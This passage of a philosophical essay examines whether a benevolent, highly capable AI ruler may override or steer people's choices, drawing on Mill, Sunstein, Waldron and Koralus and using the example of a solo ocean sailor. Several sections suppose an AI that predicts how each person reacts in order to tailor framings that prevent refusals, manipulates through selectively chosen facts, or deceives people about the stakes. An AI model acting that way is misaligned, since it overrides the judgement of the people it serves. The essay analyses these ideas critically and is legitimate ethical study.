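Ben-Moshe worries that doctors may mistake their own values for the patient's ideal ones. The assumed AI would not make that mistake, but a skilled persuader might be able to lead the sailor by honest argument to either conclusion, depending on which considerations it raised first. She "could" reach either one by deliberating, so the AI would be choosing between them. Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that rulers who claim to know people's real selves can bully them and call it freedom. If the AI thinks she would change her mind after reflection, it can ask her to reflect. If she reflects and still wants to go, she has not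 come to hold the view the AI attributed to her real self, and the AI has only its own prediction to set against her decision.

### What developers ask of AI systems now

AI companies already have written rules about when their systems should defer to users. In its January 2026 constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh a person's welfare against their autonomy when they want help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, and generally to favour autonomy. In its Model Spec, OpenAI similarly asks its models to respect such choices while raising any concerns about the user's well-being. An assistant following either document could warn the sailor about her crossing and then help her plan it.

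Anthropic and OpenAI both make exceptions for minors and people in crisis. Anthropic wants Claude to give age-appropriate answers if there are signs that a user is a minor, but not to guess someone's age from weak evidence. If a life is at risk, Claude should point the user to emergency services, even if the business deploying it has instructed otherwise. OpenAI's principles for under-18s, added in December 2025, put teenagers' safety ahead of goals such as intellectual freedom. OpenAI also forbids its models to encourage self-harm in users of any age. These exceptions fit a threshold view of competence, since neither company treats an adult as incompetent just because the model knows more than she does. The rules are also for assistants that can warn users or refuse requests but cannot take control of what a user is doing.

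Regulators have mostly complained about too little protection. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued it in June, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and in some cases assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says its protections for different age groups lead the industry. Someone who opposes paternalism could support most of what the states want, because the choices of children and people with delusions are the least likely to be voluntary.

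The harder problem is identifying these people. In September 2025 OpenAI said that when it was unsure of a user's age it would provide the under-18 version of ChatGPT, and let adults prove their age to get the full version. This resembles Feinberg's temporary interference, and it would affect many adults. Suppose a system has a million users, a tenth of them minors, and correctly classifies 95% of each group. It would treat 95,000 minors and 45,000 adults as minors, so nearly a third of the people it restricted would be adults. A company that fears lawsuits over the minors it misses, but not over the adults it restricts, has a reason to accept wrongly restricting even more adults.

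## AI that steers choices without removing options

An AI that leaves every option open can still influence what people choose by deciding what they see first or what happens if they do nothing. Sunstein has argued that AI could use this influence to improve people's lives while leaving them free to refuse. If he is right, a benevolent AI ruler would seldom need to override anyone. But the freedom to refuse protects people less when the AI can predict who will refuse and what would change their minds.

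### From nudges to choice engines

Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler popularised this kind of steering in their 2008 book *Nudge*. A nudge predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing their financial incentives. *Misconceptions about nudges* (Sunstein, 2018) counts reminders, warnings and GPS directions as nudges, but not taxes or fines. In the standard example, an employer enrols everyone in a workplace pension and lets anyone opt out, because many employees never get round to joining. According to *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* (Sunstein, 2016), the aim is to make choosers better off "as judged by themselves".

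A nudge that treats everyone alike can fail to help the people who need it. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein 2024) cites evidence that calorie labels affect people with self-control problems less than people without them. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show the same pattern, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about $1 not to see them. A label could therefore improve the average diet while leaving the people it was meant to help no healthier and more ashamed.

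Sunstein's remedy is the "choice engine", a system that learns about a person and then recommends what she should choose. Suppose a woman is comparing two cars. Car A costs $2,000 more than car B but will save her fuel worth $5,000 in today's money. Gillingham and colleagues, whom Sunstein cites, found that car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as equal to only 16 to 39 cents on the purchase price. If she counts each dollar as 30 cents, the saving seems worth $1,500 to her, so she buys car B. A choice engine would work like this:

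1. It collects data. She tells it her budget, how far she drives and what she likes in a car.
2. It models how her choice might go wrong. She may not know what the fuel will cost, since miles per gallon are hard to convert into money. Or she may know and give the future too little weight.
3. It makes a personal recommendation. It might rank several cars as good, better and best, or show her car A as the best for her.
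4. She accepts or refuses. She can still ask to see car B and buy it.

If the engine is right about her, accepting makes her $3,000 better off. But if car B is roomier and the extra room is worth $3,500 to her, car B is the better choice by $500, and the engine has mistaken a preference for a bias. Sunstein insists on a high degree of freedom of choice largely because people care about different things, and in this case she could correct the engine's mistake by refusing.

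Engines can be more or less paternalistic. One might only list suitable cars, while another might show an "are you sure?" prompt and require several clicks before selling her car B. Sunstein also describes a highly paternalistic engine that forbids every option but the one it favours, which would override people instead of steering them. He doesn't rule out bans and mandates, since in *Brave New World?* he calls freedom of choice "only a presumption", which large enough harms to people's future selves might defeat. An AI that knew exactly how much she valued the extra room would also weaken his main reason for letting her refuse. *Liberal AI* (Sunstein 2026) puts more weight on dignity and personal autonomy, which could justify a right to refuse even an engine that knew her tastes perfectly.

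Engines can also steer people for the sake of others, which is not paternalism. For instance, an engine could add the cost of a car's carbon emissions to its price when ranking it. *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026) describes a five-week randomised trial in which researchers in Beijing tried personalised steering of this kind on 233 university residents. An AI agent wrote messages encouraging each resident to save electricity and hot water, and updated them using the resident's profile and past interactions. The researchers compared these messages with conventional nudges.

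### Sunstein's safeguards

Sunstein warns that a choice engine might have too little information about a person, or have biases of its own, including some that humans don't share. Its designers might also care more about making money from the person than about the person's welfare. He asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, and it suggested showing buyers much more expensive cars first and quoting the monthly payment instead of the total price.

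Sunstein wants governments to adapt consumer protection law to AI. The law might ban hidden fees and options that are clearly worse in every respect than another on offer. He also wants regulators to check how engines present choices for signs of deception and manipulation. He had already called for government nudges to be transparent and publicly debated, with independent monitoring of their results. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI* (2025), he discussed the case for a right not to be manipulated.

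These safeguards mostly protect against ignorant or self-interested designers, and the benevolent AI ruler is assumed to be neither. The relevant objections are those that apply even to an engine that does exactly what Sunstein hopes.

### Who decides what counts as better

Brendan McCord makes such an objection in Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to *Liberal AI*. A choice engine steers a person towards what she would choose if she were well informed and free from bias. McCord points out that someone has to decide which of her wishes are biases, and argues that the engine will. When the car buyer counts a future dollar as 30 cents, she may be short-sighted, or she may badly need the money this year. If the engine decides that she is short-sighted, it judges her choice by a standard it has set itself.

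McCord thinks the problem grows over time. Each recommendation a user accepts shapes what she wants next, until she wants what the engine recommends. The more often the engine is right, the more sensible it is to defer to it, and the less she practices judging for herself. She can still refuse, but she gradually loses any independent view on which to base a refusal. McCord adds that someone used to deferring to a good engine is the least able to notice if it starts to exploit her.

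Before anyone proposed AI choice engines, the economist Robert Sugden argued that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two interpretations of "better off, as judged by themselves". The phrase could refer to the judgement a person actually makes, or to the one she would make with full information and no biases. An engine that uses the second interpretation can tell her she is better off by her own standards even when she says she isn't.

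Sunstein's best answer is that people may reasonably choose not to choose. In a talk summarised in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Second-order agency*, he argues that people who find a decision burdensome may want to delegate it to a doctor, an employer or an AI. Delegating is also an exercise of agency, and an institution that forces them to decide anyway is itself paternalistic. This is a strong reply to anyone who would ban choice engines to preserve people's judgement.

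Sunstein's answer is weaker on the question of who sets the standard. A driver using GPS enters the destination herself, whereas a choice engine may infer what its user's goal ought to be. *Brave New World?* suggests letting people choose between a simple engine and a detailed one. It also suggests that AI could assign them one, based on what it predicts they would choose if they were informed and unbiased. In the second case, the AI makes the decision to delegate for them. Sunstein's answer works best if the car buyer sets the terms herself, for instance by telling the engine whether to correct for her impatience before it ranks any cars.

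### Working around people's weaknesses

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected to being managed in this way when he reviewed Sunstein's *Why Nudge?* for The New York Review of Books in 2014. Automatic enrolment in a pension uses the same inertia that kept the employee from joining, and she ends up with savings but is no better at making decisions. Waldron complained that "my choosing is being made a mere means to my ends by somebody else". He accepted that individual nudges often look sensible, and objected mainly to "nudge-world", in which officials arrange almost every decision this way. An AI that handled most everyday choices could create such a world.

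Sunstein replied that many nudges, such as calorie labels, give people information that makes them better able to choose. Others, such as putting fruit at the front of a cafeteria, leave people free to choose. He also argued that steering is unavoidable. A pension scheme must have some rule for employees who never return the form, and people with little time or money may welcome a good one.

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, disputes that steering is unavoidable in any important sense. Urban planning isn't inevitable just because every city has a layout, since many old cities grew up without a plan. Likewise, every choice has a setting, but nobody has to design it to change what people choose. This is a fair point about human officials, who often don't know how a form's layout will affect anyone. It is weaker for a very capable AI. If the AI knows that one layout will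 lead the car buyer to car A and another to car B, it cannot use either without knowing the result, so Sunstein's argument is stronger for AI than for governments.

The philosopher Joseph Heath offers another defence of nudging in *Waldron, Sunstein, and nudge paternalism*, published in In Due Course. When he needs to take papers to work, he leans them against the front door so that he will trip over them. This doesn't improve his memory, but it gets him what he wants, and he sees no loss of dignity in it. People also ask their partners to help them resist temptation. Heath judges an influence by whether the person would endorse it. But he put the papers there himself, whereas if an AI rearranged his hallway because it predicted that he would approve, it would be acting on its own judgement about him, even if the prediction was correct.

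Many people seem to object to some defaults more than others. Hagman and colleagues surveyed 952 Swedes and Americans, in a study Sunstein discusses. Over 80% in both countries accepted messages telling taxpayers that paying tax is right, but only 42.9% of the Americans accepted automatic registration as an organ donor, and 45.7% an automatic carbon charge on flights. Sunstein suggests that people dislike having their inertia used against them when the result could be expensive or morally troubling to them, and would rather make an active choice. He notes that he and Thaler argued in *Nudge* for asking people, when they get a driving licence, whether they want to be organ donors. This gives Waldron some of what he wants for at least one important decision.

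### Refusing when the AI can predict it

Sunstein describes the freedom to refuse a nudge as a "safety valve" against official error. This safeguard works if people tend to refuse nudges that are wrong for them. An AI that can predict refusals could prevent most of them without removing any option.

Suppose 100 people plan to cross the ocean alone, and the AI wants to keep them ashore. Each person can still choose to sail with a single click, but the AI has five ways to present the decision, such as listing a safer route first or opening with a message from a worried relative. Each presentation would persuade 60 of the 100 to stay, and a person's response to one is independent of their response to the others. If the AI uses the same presentation for everyone, 40 people sail. If it can predict how each person would react to all five, it can show each of them one that works, and the only people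 who sail are those whom none of the five would persuade. That is 0.4⁵ of the group, or about one person in 100.

In practice, some people would sail whichever presentation they saw. If ten of the 100 are like this, and the other 90 still respond to each presentation independently, about ten people sail. The option to refuse protects these ten, but does little for people who are easier to sway and would have sailed after a plain statement of the facts. It also stops being a good check on the AI. A low rate of refusal is normally some evidence that a default suits people, but here it would show only that the AI had found what worked on each of them.

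Small obstacles raise the same problem. A three-minute form might be enough to make one sailor give up, while another would give up only if the form took ten minutes. Neither form is much of a burden, but an AI that matched the form to the person could stop both sailors.

The AI could use the same predictions to leave people alone. Some households would pay not to receive reports on their energy use, and Sunstein suggests sending the reports only to people who want them and would benefit. If the AI predicts that the sailor will understand the forecast and go anyway, it can give her the forecast once and then help her prepare. The right to refuse loses its value when the AI tries to prevent the refusals it predicts, not merely because it can predict them.

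Current systems are probably far from this kind of control. Digital twins are poor at telling individuals apart, and people were only slightly more likely to follow GPT-4o's advice when it had personal information about them. The evidence for ordinary nudges is also disputed. Koralus cites a 2022 analysis by Maier and colleagues that found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Conversation may influence people more than defaults do. Koralus also cites a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories.

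### Where steering becomes manipulation

According to Sunstein, philosophers generally agree that an action can count as manipulative if it subverts people's capacity for rational deliberation. Reminding someone of a doctor's appointment plainly does not do this, but defaults are harder to classify. Studies that Sunstein cites found that telling people about a default, and the reason for it, generally does not weaken its effect. He takes this as evidence that defaults do not depend on secrecy. But it also means disclosure may not be enough to get people to think the decision through.

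An AI could manipulate people without saying anything false. Waldron's example is drink-driving. American adults report about 112 million drunken drives a year, and 10,228 people died in alcohol-related crashes in 2010, fewer than one death per 10,000 drives. Lawmakers prefer to say that alcohol is responsible for 31% of traffic deaths. This is true and discourages drink-driving, but a driver can learn almost nothing from it about how dangerous one trip is. Similarly, an AI could tell the sailor that the crossing would make her hundreds of times likelier to die this month, without mentioning that she has a 95% chance of surviving it.

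An AI can know what effect a statement will have without being manipulative. Otherwise, a good enough predictor would manipulate people every time it spoke. A more useful test is whether the AI would have given her the same facts, in the same light, if the facts were unchanged but it wanted her to sail. If not, it was choosing them for their effect on her and not to help her understand. The AI passes this test if it gives her the 5% figure and the reasons behind it, but fails if it shows her a picture of her parents crying, chosen because it predicts the picture will sway her. The AI may still argue for staying ashore, as long as she knows that it is arguing and would have received the same facts either way.

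Under Dworkin's conditions, steering is paternalistic only if it limits someone's liberty or autonomy. An honest recommendation that a car buyer can easily ignore limits neither, though Sunstein is willing to call it mildly paternalistic. Manipulating her for her own good limits her autonomy, even if she can still buy any of the cars.

### AI that asks questions

Koralus wants AI to help people reach their own conclusions instead of steering them towards the AI's. He compares such an AI to a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students face the main questions about a subject but lets them reach different answers from the tutor's. He calls the goal "erotetic equilibrium", a judgement that the person would keep whichever further relevant questions she considered.

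He gives the example of ordering dinner through an app. A customer in a hurry chooses fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, which is what he would choose after long reflection. If the app shows him a large banner about today's most popular dish, he may worry about missing out and order that instead. The banner removes no options and might be well meant, but it can lead him to give up a choice he would stand by if he questioned it for one he wouldn't.

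Koralus also argues that personalised steering is hard for the public to scrutinise. If an AI warns one person about sugar but not her neighbour, the two have no shared experience to discuss or complain about. He therefore wants people to own and control their AI systems, with strong privacy and a choice of competing products. This arrangement would suit an AI adviser better than an AI ruler, since people could replace a system they controlled.

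Sunstein could reply that somebody has to choose the questions and their order, so questioning also steers people. People also don't want to be questioned every time they buy something as minor as a toaster. His rule is to weigh the burden of making a decision against the harm of getting it wrong, which favours a default for the toaster and careful questions for an ocean crossing. Koralus accepts that people cannot question everything. He also accepts that questions can manipulate, so he requires that the AI itself seek the truth.

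A very capable AI might be able to predict where every series of questions would lead the sailor and pick one that ended with her staying ashore. It could ask what she would do if the mast broke in the second week, and whether she had ever spent a week alone. These are good questions that she ought to be able to answer. But if it would have asked another question to get her to sail, such as how she would feel at seventy about never having gone, it should ask her that too.

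## Individuality, self-development and experiments in living

An AI that asked the sailor good questions would still leave the decision to her. In chapter III of *On Liberty*, Mill argues that making one's own decisions matters even when somebody else could decide better. He gives three arguments, which he does not separate: people develop their abilities by choosing, a life is better for being the person's own, and everybody learns from seeing different ways of life tried out. An all-knowing AI would weaken some of these arguments much more than others.

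Mill came close to considering such a ruler in his objections to living by custom. The experience behind a custom may be too narrow, or people may have misinterpreted it. A custom that suits most people may not suit a particular person. And even if a custom is good and suits him, someone who follows it only because it is the custom "gains no practice either in discerning or in desiring what is best." The AI is assumed to have wide experience, interpret it correctly and fit its decisions to each person, so only the last objection applies to it. Mill also conceded that someone might be "guided in some good path, and kept out of harm's way" without using his own judgement, but asked what such a person would be worth as a human being.

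Mill accepted guidance from exceptional people. He thought popular governments had done best when they listened to "a more highly gifted and instructed One or Few". Such people could claim "freedom to point out the way", but not the power to force others along it, because that power would stop everyone else from developing and corrupt whoever held it. The AI is assumed to be incorruptible, but its rule might still stop people from developing.

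### Abilities that weaken with disuse

Mill held that the mental and moral powers, like muscles, "are improved only by being used". A person who lets others plan his life only has to copy, but to plan it himself he has to observe his situation, foresee what might happen, decide between the possibilities and have the self-control to stick to his decision.

This is a claim about how skills work, and researchers have tested something like it with AI tutors. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with nearly a thousand high-school students. According to the working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the school was in Turkey and the students were reviewing mathematics they had already covered in class. Some practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which used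 the same model with instructions designed to protect learning. A third group had no AI, and afterwards all three groups worked without it.

| Group | Grades while practising, compared with no AI | Grades afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | Little or no harm |

According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, most students with GPT Base asked for the answer, which was right only 51% of the time. An AI that made no mistakes would not have taught them wrong answers, but it would have given them even less reason to work out the problems themselves.

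Other trials have found that AI helps people learn. KQED, an American public broadcaster, reported on a Harvard experiment in which physics students learned more than twice as much from an AI tutor in their dormitories as in their usual class, and in less time. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, which tested 274 people on mathematics problems, those who got ChatGPT's help improved by 17% and those who got no help by 1.85%. *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (2025) describes a trial with four high-school classes in which AI sessions replaced ordinary English homework. The students learned at least as much, and one group learned significantly more. The results probably differ mainly because some of these systems did the students' work for them, while others explained it or made the students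 do it themselves.

The evidence about professionals is thinner. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out possible growths in the bowel. Before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. After they began using it for some patients, the rate fell to 22.4% among those they examined without it. The study compared 1,443 patients but did not assign them at random, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall.

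*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 programmers, most of them junior, learned to use an unfamiliar code library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the programmers who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. Those who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who had it write the code.

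Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's *Generative AI at Work* (2025), a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, is more encouraging. Agents who received AI suggestions about what to say to customers resolved about 15% more problems an hour. When the AI went down, they still worked faster than they had before they got it, which suggests that they had learned from its suggestions.

These studies all involved people learning or doing a particular task. None tested whether people who let an AI make their personal decisions become worse at making them. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, predicts that they would. He imagines an AI much cleverer than people that acts in their best interests and in effect puts humanity under a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian decides for someone who cannot. He expects people to lose their skill at critical thinking, making decisions and even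 caring for one another. This is plausible, since some of the experiments found losses after quite short use, but the size of the effect is a guess.

### Whether arranged practice is enough

An AI that knew all this could arrange for people to practise making decisions. It could leave them every decision in which a mistake would do little harm, give them harder ones as they improved, and withhold its opinion until they had formed their own.

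Some evidence suggests that this can work. gentic.news' *GPT-4o Tutor Boosts High School Test Scores by 0.15 Standard Deviations* describes a randomised trial in which an AI chose problems to suit each student, and final test scores rose modestly. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* examined students' ability to manage their own learning, which is closer to what Mill cared about. It concluded that AI could support this ability if its designers stopped it from supplying answers and had it emphasise strategy and reflection.

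How much skill people would lose under such a ruler depends on which decisions it took over. Suppose a person loses a tenth of her skill at choosing each year, and full practice would restore a tenth of the maximum, with less practice restoring proportionally less. Her skill will eventually settle at a share of the maximum equal to the share of her practice that she keeps. If the AI takes over 2% of her decisions, and every decision gives equal practice, her skill settles at 98%. But the AI would take over the gravest decisions, and people may learn most from those. If that 2% had given her 40% of her practice, her skill would settle at 60%.

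Self-control may be especially hard to practise when little is at stake. Someone who has decided to leave a secure job learns whether she can live with the decision only when money runs short. Pilots learn to handle engine failures in simulators, but they are preparing for real flights, on which nobody cleverer will take the controls. If an AI took over whenever the danger became serious, people would never move beyond practice. The AI could make the practice more realistic by deceiving them about the stakes, as Tegmark's "Protector God" might, but then they would be wrong about how much of their lives they controlled.

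Even so, an AI could probably arrange enough practice to keep people reasonably capable, especially if it left them some serious decisions. The usual reason for wanting this would also be weaker. Bastani and colleagues say that people need skills partly because AI makes mistakes and somebody must check its work, but the work of the AI assumed here would not need checking.

Mill also argued that it matters what people are like, and not only what they get done. He asked his readers to imagine "automatons in human form" that could build houses, fight battles, try legal cases and even say prayers, and said that exchanging people for them would be a considerable loss. If he was right, the ability to run one's own life is worth having even when a machine could run it better, just as the ability to play the piano is worth having even when there are recordings.

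That gives a benevolent AI a good reason to leave people many of their decisions, but it does not protect any particular one. The sailor has spent years planning voyages and handling boats. If the AI forbids this crossing, she will be almost as capable as before.

### A life of one's own

Mill's remark that a person's own way of living is best "because it is his own mode" applies to each decision. It is easy to confuse with another argument he made alongside it. Mill wrote that a man cannot get boots that fit unless they are made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and that fitting him with a life must be at least as hard. This is a good argument against a single pattern of life for everybody, but the assumed AI can tailor a life to each person, so it has no need to let people search for one that fits.

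Suppose two women live outwardly identical lives, with the same work, friends and voyages. The first chose her life, while an AI assigned the second hers after correctly working out what she would have chosen. If a life gains something from being the person's own work, the first woman has something the second lacks. A more accurate AI would not help, because this one already predicted the second woman's choices correctly. Similarly, someone who fills in a crossword by copying the answers from the back of the book has not solved it.

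A critic such as Conly, who gives autonomy little weight, could accept that there is a difference but deny that it is large. People don't choose their parents, their first language or the century they live in, yet they still regard their lives as their own. Few would feel that their lives were less their own because an engineer decided how to treat their drinking water.

The critic could also argue that concern for the sailor's autonomy is a reason to stop her, because she can make no more choices if she dies. If she would otherwise live another 50 years, a 5% risk of death takes away an average of two and a half years in which she could have directed her own life. An AI acting to protect her autonomy might therefore keep her ashore, removing this choice to preserve the thousands she could make later.

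This reply assumes that choices are interchangeable. If she has worked towards the crossing since she was twenty, two and a half more years of choosing what to eat and where to live may be poor compensation. But the reply works well for choices people hardly care about. Forgetting to fasten a seat belt does not make someone's journey any more her own, and the AI could fasten it without taking much from her.

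Mill complained that his contemporaries never asked themselves what they preferred, only what people in their position usually did, until they had "no nature to follow". The critic can reply that if this is true of many people, their lives are not their own work even when nobody interferes with them, so an AI that overrode them would take away little and might even push them into lives that suited them better. But Mill also warned that the spirit of improvement is not always a spirit of liberty, because it may try to force improvements on people who do not want them. A woman who takes up painting because the AI ordered her to be more original is still following instructions, though she might come to love it.

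Krook disagrees with the critic and holds that nothing could compensate people for the loss of their autonomy. His main example is the claim by American slave owners that their slaves were happy. He quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, saying that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. But this shows that the slave owners were wrong about the facts, whereas people under a benevolent AI would by assumption be doing well, so the example cannot show how much autonomy matters by itself. Krook also says that once AI is much cleverer than people, it will be illogical for them to make their own decisions and get worse results. This conflicts with his first claim, because if nothing can compensate for lost autonomy, it is logical to accept worse results to keep it.

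Ownership of one's choices therefore still matters even if the AI is always right, but how much it matters is disputed and may differ between choices and between people.

### Mill's own life as an experiment

Mill's remaining argument is that people learn from each other's ways of living. He thought anyone who wished should be able to test a way of life, so that in time it would become clear which new habits deserved to spread. He expected only a few people to find anything better than existing practice, but thought that without them life would become "a stagnant pool".

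In *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gave the best-known account of how such a test works, using Mill's own life as the main example. His father, James Mill, educated him according to the principles of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasure is the only good and that pleasures differ only in amount. At twenty, the younger Mill fell into a long depression. In a passage of his autobiography quoted in *Mill on Ethics & Religion*, he describes himself as a well-equipped ship with a rudder "but no sail". He could still reason about what would make people happy, but he no longer wanted it.

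Bentham's theory gave Mill no good explanation of his crisis and no remedy for it. He recovered partly by reading poetry, especially Wordsworth's, and came to believe that some pleasures are higher in kind than others and that people have to cultivate feeling as well as reason. Anderson treats this as evidence against Bentham's view of the good. *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (Schliesser 2024) quotes her test that a view of the good must be "personally compelling" to the person who lives by it and able to explain and resolve that person's crisis.

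Mill's life alone is weak evidence for a general theory. He might have become depressed under any upbringing, and a follower of Bentham could say that the poetry gave him more pleasure. Anderson's account is more persuasive about what kind of evidence counts. Mill could not have settled the matter by argument alone, because he still found the arguments for the theory convincing when it failed him.

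### If the AI could predict every result

Mill said that different experiments of living were useful "while mankind are imperfect". That looks like a condition, which might no longer hold under an all-knowing AI. If the AI already knows how every way of life turns out, it can publish the results and spare people the failures.

An AI that knew a great deal but not everything would still need some experiments. Suppose 1,000 similar people have a way of life worth 10 to each of them. One of them wants to try another, which the AI thinks has a 10% chance of being worth 12 and a 90% chance of being worth 5. On average it is worth 5.7, so an AI that considered only her own good would stop her. But if it works, the other 999 can each gain 2 by copying her. At a 10% chance of success, her attempt is worth an average of about 200 to the others combined, so an AI that cared about all of them should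 let her go ahead.

One volunteer would be enough to test a new way of life, though. If it fails, a second person who tries it can teach others very little. By the time an AI can estimate the risk of a solo crossing at 5%, many people have already made one, so the sailor cannot justify hers by what others would learn from it.

A person whose AI can predict how her life will go may still have something to learn by living it. The AI could have told the young Mill that he would break down at twenty and that poetry would help, and the warning might have spared him some misery. But he would still have had to read the poems and be moved by them. In his autobiography, quoted in *Mill on Ethics & Religion*, he wrote that knowing a feeling would make him happy "did not give me the feeling". Similarly, someone may be right to believe a forecast that she will find a life worth living, but she may be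 able to learn what is worthwhile about that life only by living it.

However, this is a reason for people to experience a way of life, not yet a reason to let them choose it. If Mill needed poetry, an AI could have scheduled it for him. Someone living a good life that an AI assigned her may come to see its value as clearly as someone who chose it.

The industrialist Robert Owen tried something similar with a whole village in the early nineteenth century. At New Lanark in Scotland, where he ran the cotton mills, he housed and educated the workers and tried to make them orderly, productive and generous. Schliesser points out that Owen called this an experiment and thought it had proved principles that were true for all people at all times. The venture made a great deal of money. But Owen controlled almost everything about the villagers' surroundings and had their children taught his principles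 from an early age. If the children grew up approving of the village, this might have shown that life there was good, or only that the teaching had worked.

A person's judgment of a way of life is better evidence if she could have rejected that life. To get this evidence, an AI that assigned people ways of life as experiments would have to let them compare those lives with others and leave, so they would be making at least some of their own choices. The AI might answer that it can read their minds and doesn't need to see who leaves. It would then know the result, but the people would have to trust its claim that they had not merely got used to what it gave them.

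In *Expanding the Justificatory Framework of Mill's Experiments in Living*, Muldoon (2015) gives experiments a more public purpose. He argues that a society can justify its political culture by people's ability to reject the consensus and try alternatives, rather than by reasons everyone already shares. On this view, a society that keeps its customs because people have tried others and come back has a justification that its members can see for themselves. An AI that forbade such experiments could still tell people that they would come back to the same customs, but its reliability would be their only reason to believe this.

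Seeing another way of life may also change people's minds when arguments do not. Anderson (2015) drew on the history of American abolitionism to argue that philosophical arguments, including appeals to the Golden Rule, did little to overcome moral biases that came from racism and inequality. She thought that reliable moral progress needed experiments in living, along with deliberate efforts to correct bias. So even an AI that knew all the answers might want people to experiment, because they might not accept its answers otherwise. But the AI could weigh this benefit against others, and the benefit would not apply to an experiment that nobody else saw.

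### Whether AI makes people more alike

Mill thought that progress depended on people differing from one another, and feared that education, trade and public opinion were making them the same. Several researchers have asked whether AI makes writing and ideas more alike.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories, and let some of them get ideas from an AI. Readers rated the stories by people who could get up to five AI ideas as about 8% more novel than those written without AI, and less creative writers benefited most. Each writer therefore had a reason to use AI, but the stories written with it were more similar to each other.

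In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) had 118 people in India and the United States write about cultural subjects such as food and festivals, with or without an AI that suggested how to continue. The suggestions made the Indians' writing more like the Americans'.

By contrast, *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze et al., 2024) found that seeing many examples from ChatGPT made people's ideas more varied as a group, though no more creative individually. In the experiment, more than 800 people from over 40 countries saw examples of creative ideas and then thought of their own, which the researchers showed to later participants. The AI's examples may have interrupted a chain of people copying one another.

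Uniformity therefore seems to depend on how people use the AI. If everyone asks the same model for a plot, the plots will tend to converge, but a few unfamiliar suggestions can add variety to a group that already thinks alike. These experiments lasted minutes or hours and concerned stories and ideas, so they are only indirect evidence about ways of life. Matz and colleagues found that an AI without personal information chose the more popular films and books, which is a little closer to what Mill feared. Choice engines with detailed information about each person could reduce that tendency.

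An AI ruler could also deliberately maintain variety in how people live. It might notice that too few people were sailing alone or living in communes, and encourage more of them to try. This would produce some of the information Mill wanted, but people's differences would not be their own if the AI decided who should be different and in what way.

### An AI that counts autonomy as part of welfare

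The most serious objection to Mill's chapter is that a benevolent AI could accept nearly all of it. People's good may include using their abilities, living lives of their own and learning from one another. An AI that knew their interests would know this and would seldom override their choices. If it interfered too much, its only mistake would be misjudging what was good for them.

Riley's reading of Mill helps to describe this ruler more precisely. He borrows the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between a "culmination outcome", which is only what happens in the end, and a "comprehensive outcome", which also includes the choices and actions that led to it. An AI that considered only culmination outcomes would treat the two women with identical lives as equally well off, while one that considered comprehensive outcomes could give one of them credit for having chosen her life.

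Suppose the sailor's life ashore is worth 100 and completing the crossing would add 4. With a 5% risk of death, sailing is worth 98.8 on average, so an AI that ignored autonomy would keep her ashore. If the AI instead counts being overruled as a loss of 3, stopping her would leave her with 97, so it lets her sail.

In practice, this may be all the freedom she wants. An AI that gave autonomy a realistic weight would leave most people alone most of the time, and might interfere less than many democratic governments do now. Someone who cares only about how people's lives go would have little reason to object.

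But the AI leaves her free only while its calculation favours sailing. If better weather data raised the risk to 7%, sailing would be worth 96.7, and the AI would stop her. Her plan would be the same, and she may be just as willing to accept a 7% risk as a 5% one. The AI counts her willingness only through the 3 points it has allowed for it, so she has no further say once the danger outweighs them.

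An AI that added up everyone's autonomy might also sacrifice hers to increase other people's. If stopping her in public would make a hundred reckless beginners stay ashore and live to make many more choices, stopping her might raise the total. Riley argues that Mill rejected this kind of addition and held that general happiness increases only when at least one person's happiness rises and nobody's falls. On this reading, the AI could not offset her loss with the beginners' gains.

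In *Freedom, Experiments of Living, and the Knowledge Problem*, Thomas finds a similar tension in Sunstein's *On Liberalism* (2025). Sunstein praises experiments of living but also wants the state to help people avoid serious mistakes. Thomas objects that the state must then decide what is good for people, a question that experiments were supposed to leave open. Her objection relies partly on the state's ignorance, which the assumed AI does not share. But if the AI permits only the experiments it has already judged worthwhile, it alone decides what people may try.

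Her life lacks this even when the AI lets her sail. The AI lets her decide because it judges that deciding would be good for her, much as a parent lets a child choose her own clothes. The parent may be right about the benefits, and the child really does choose. But an adult normally expects her decision to settle the matter, whether or not making it was good for her.

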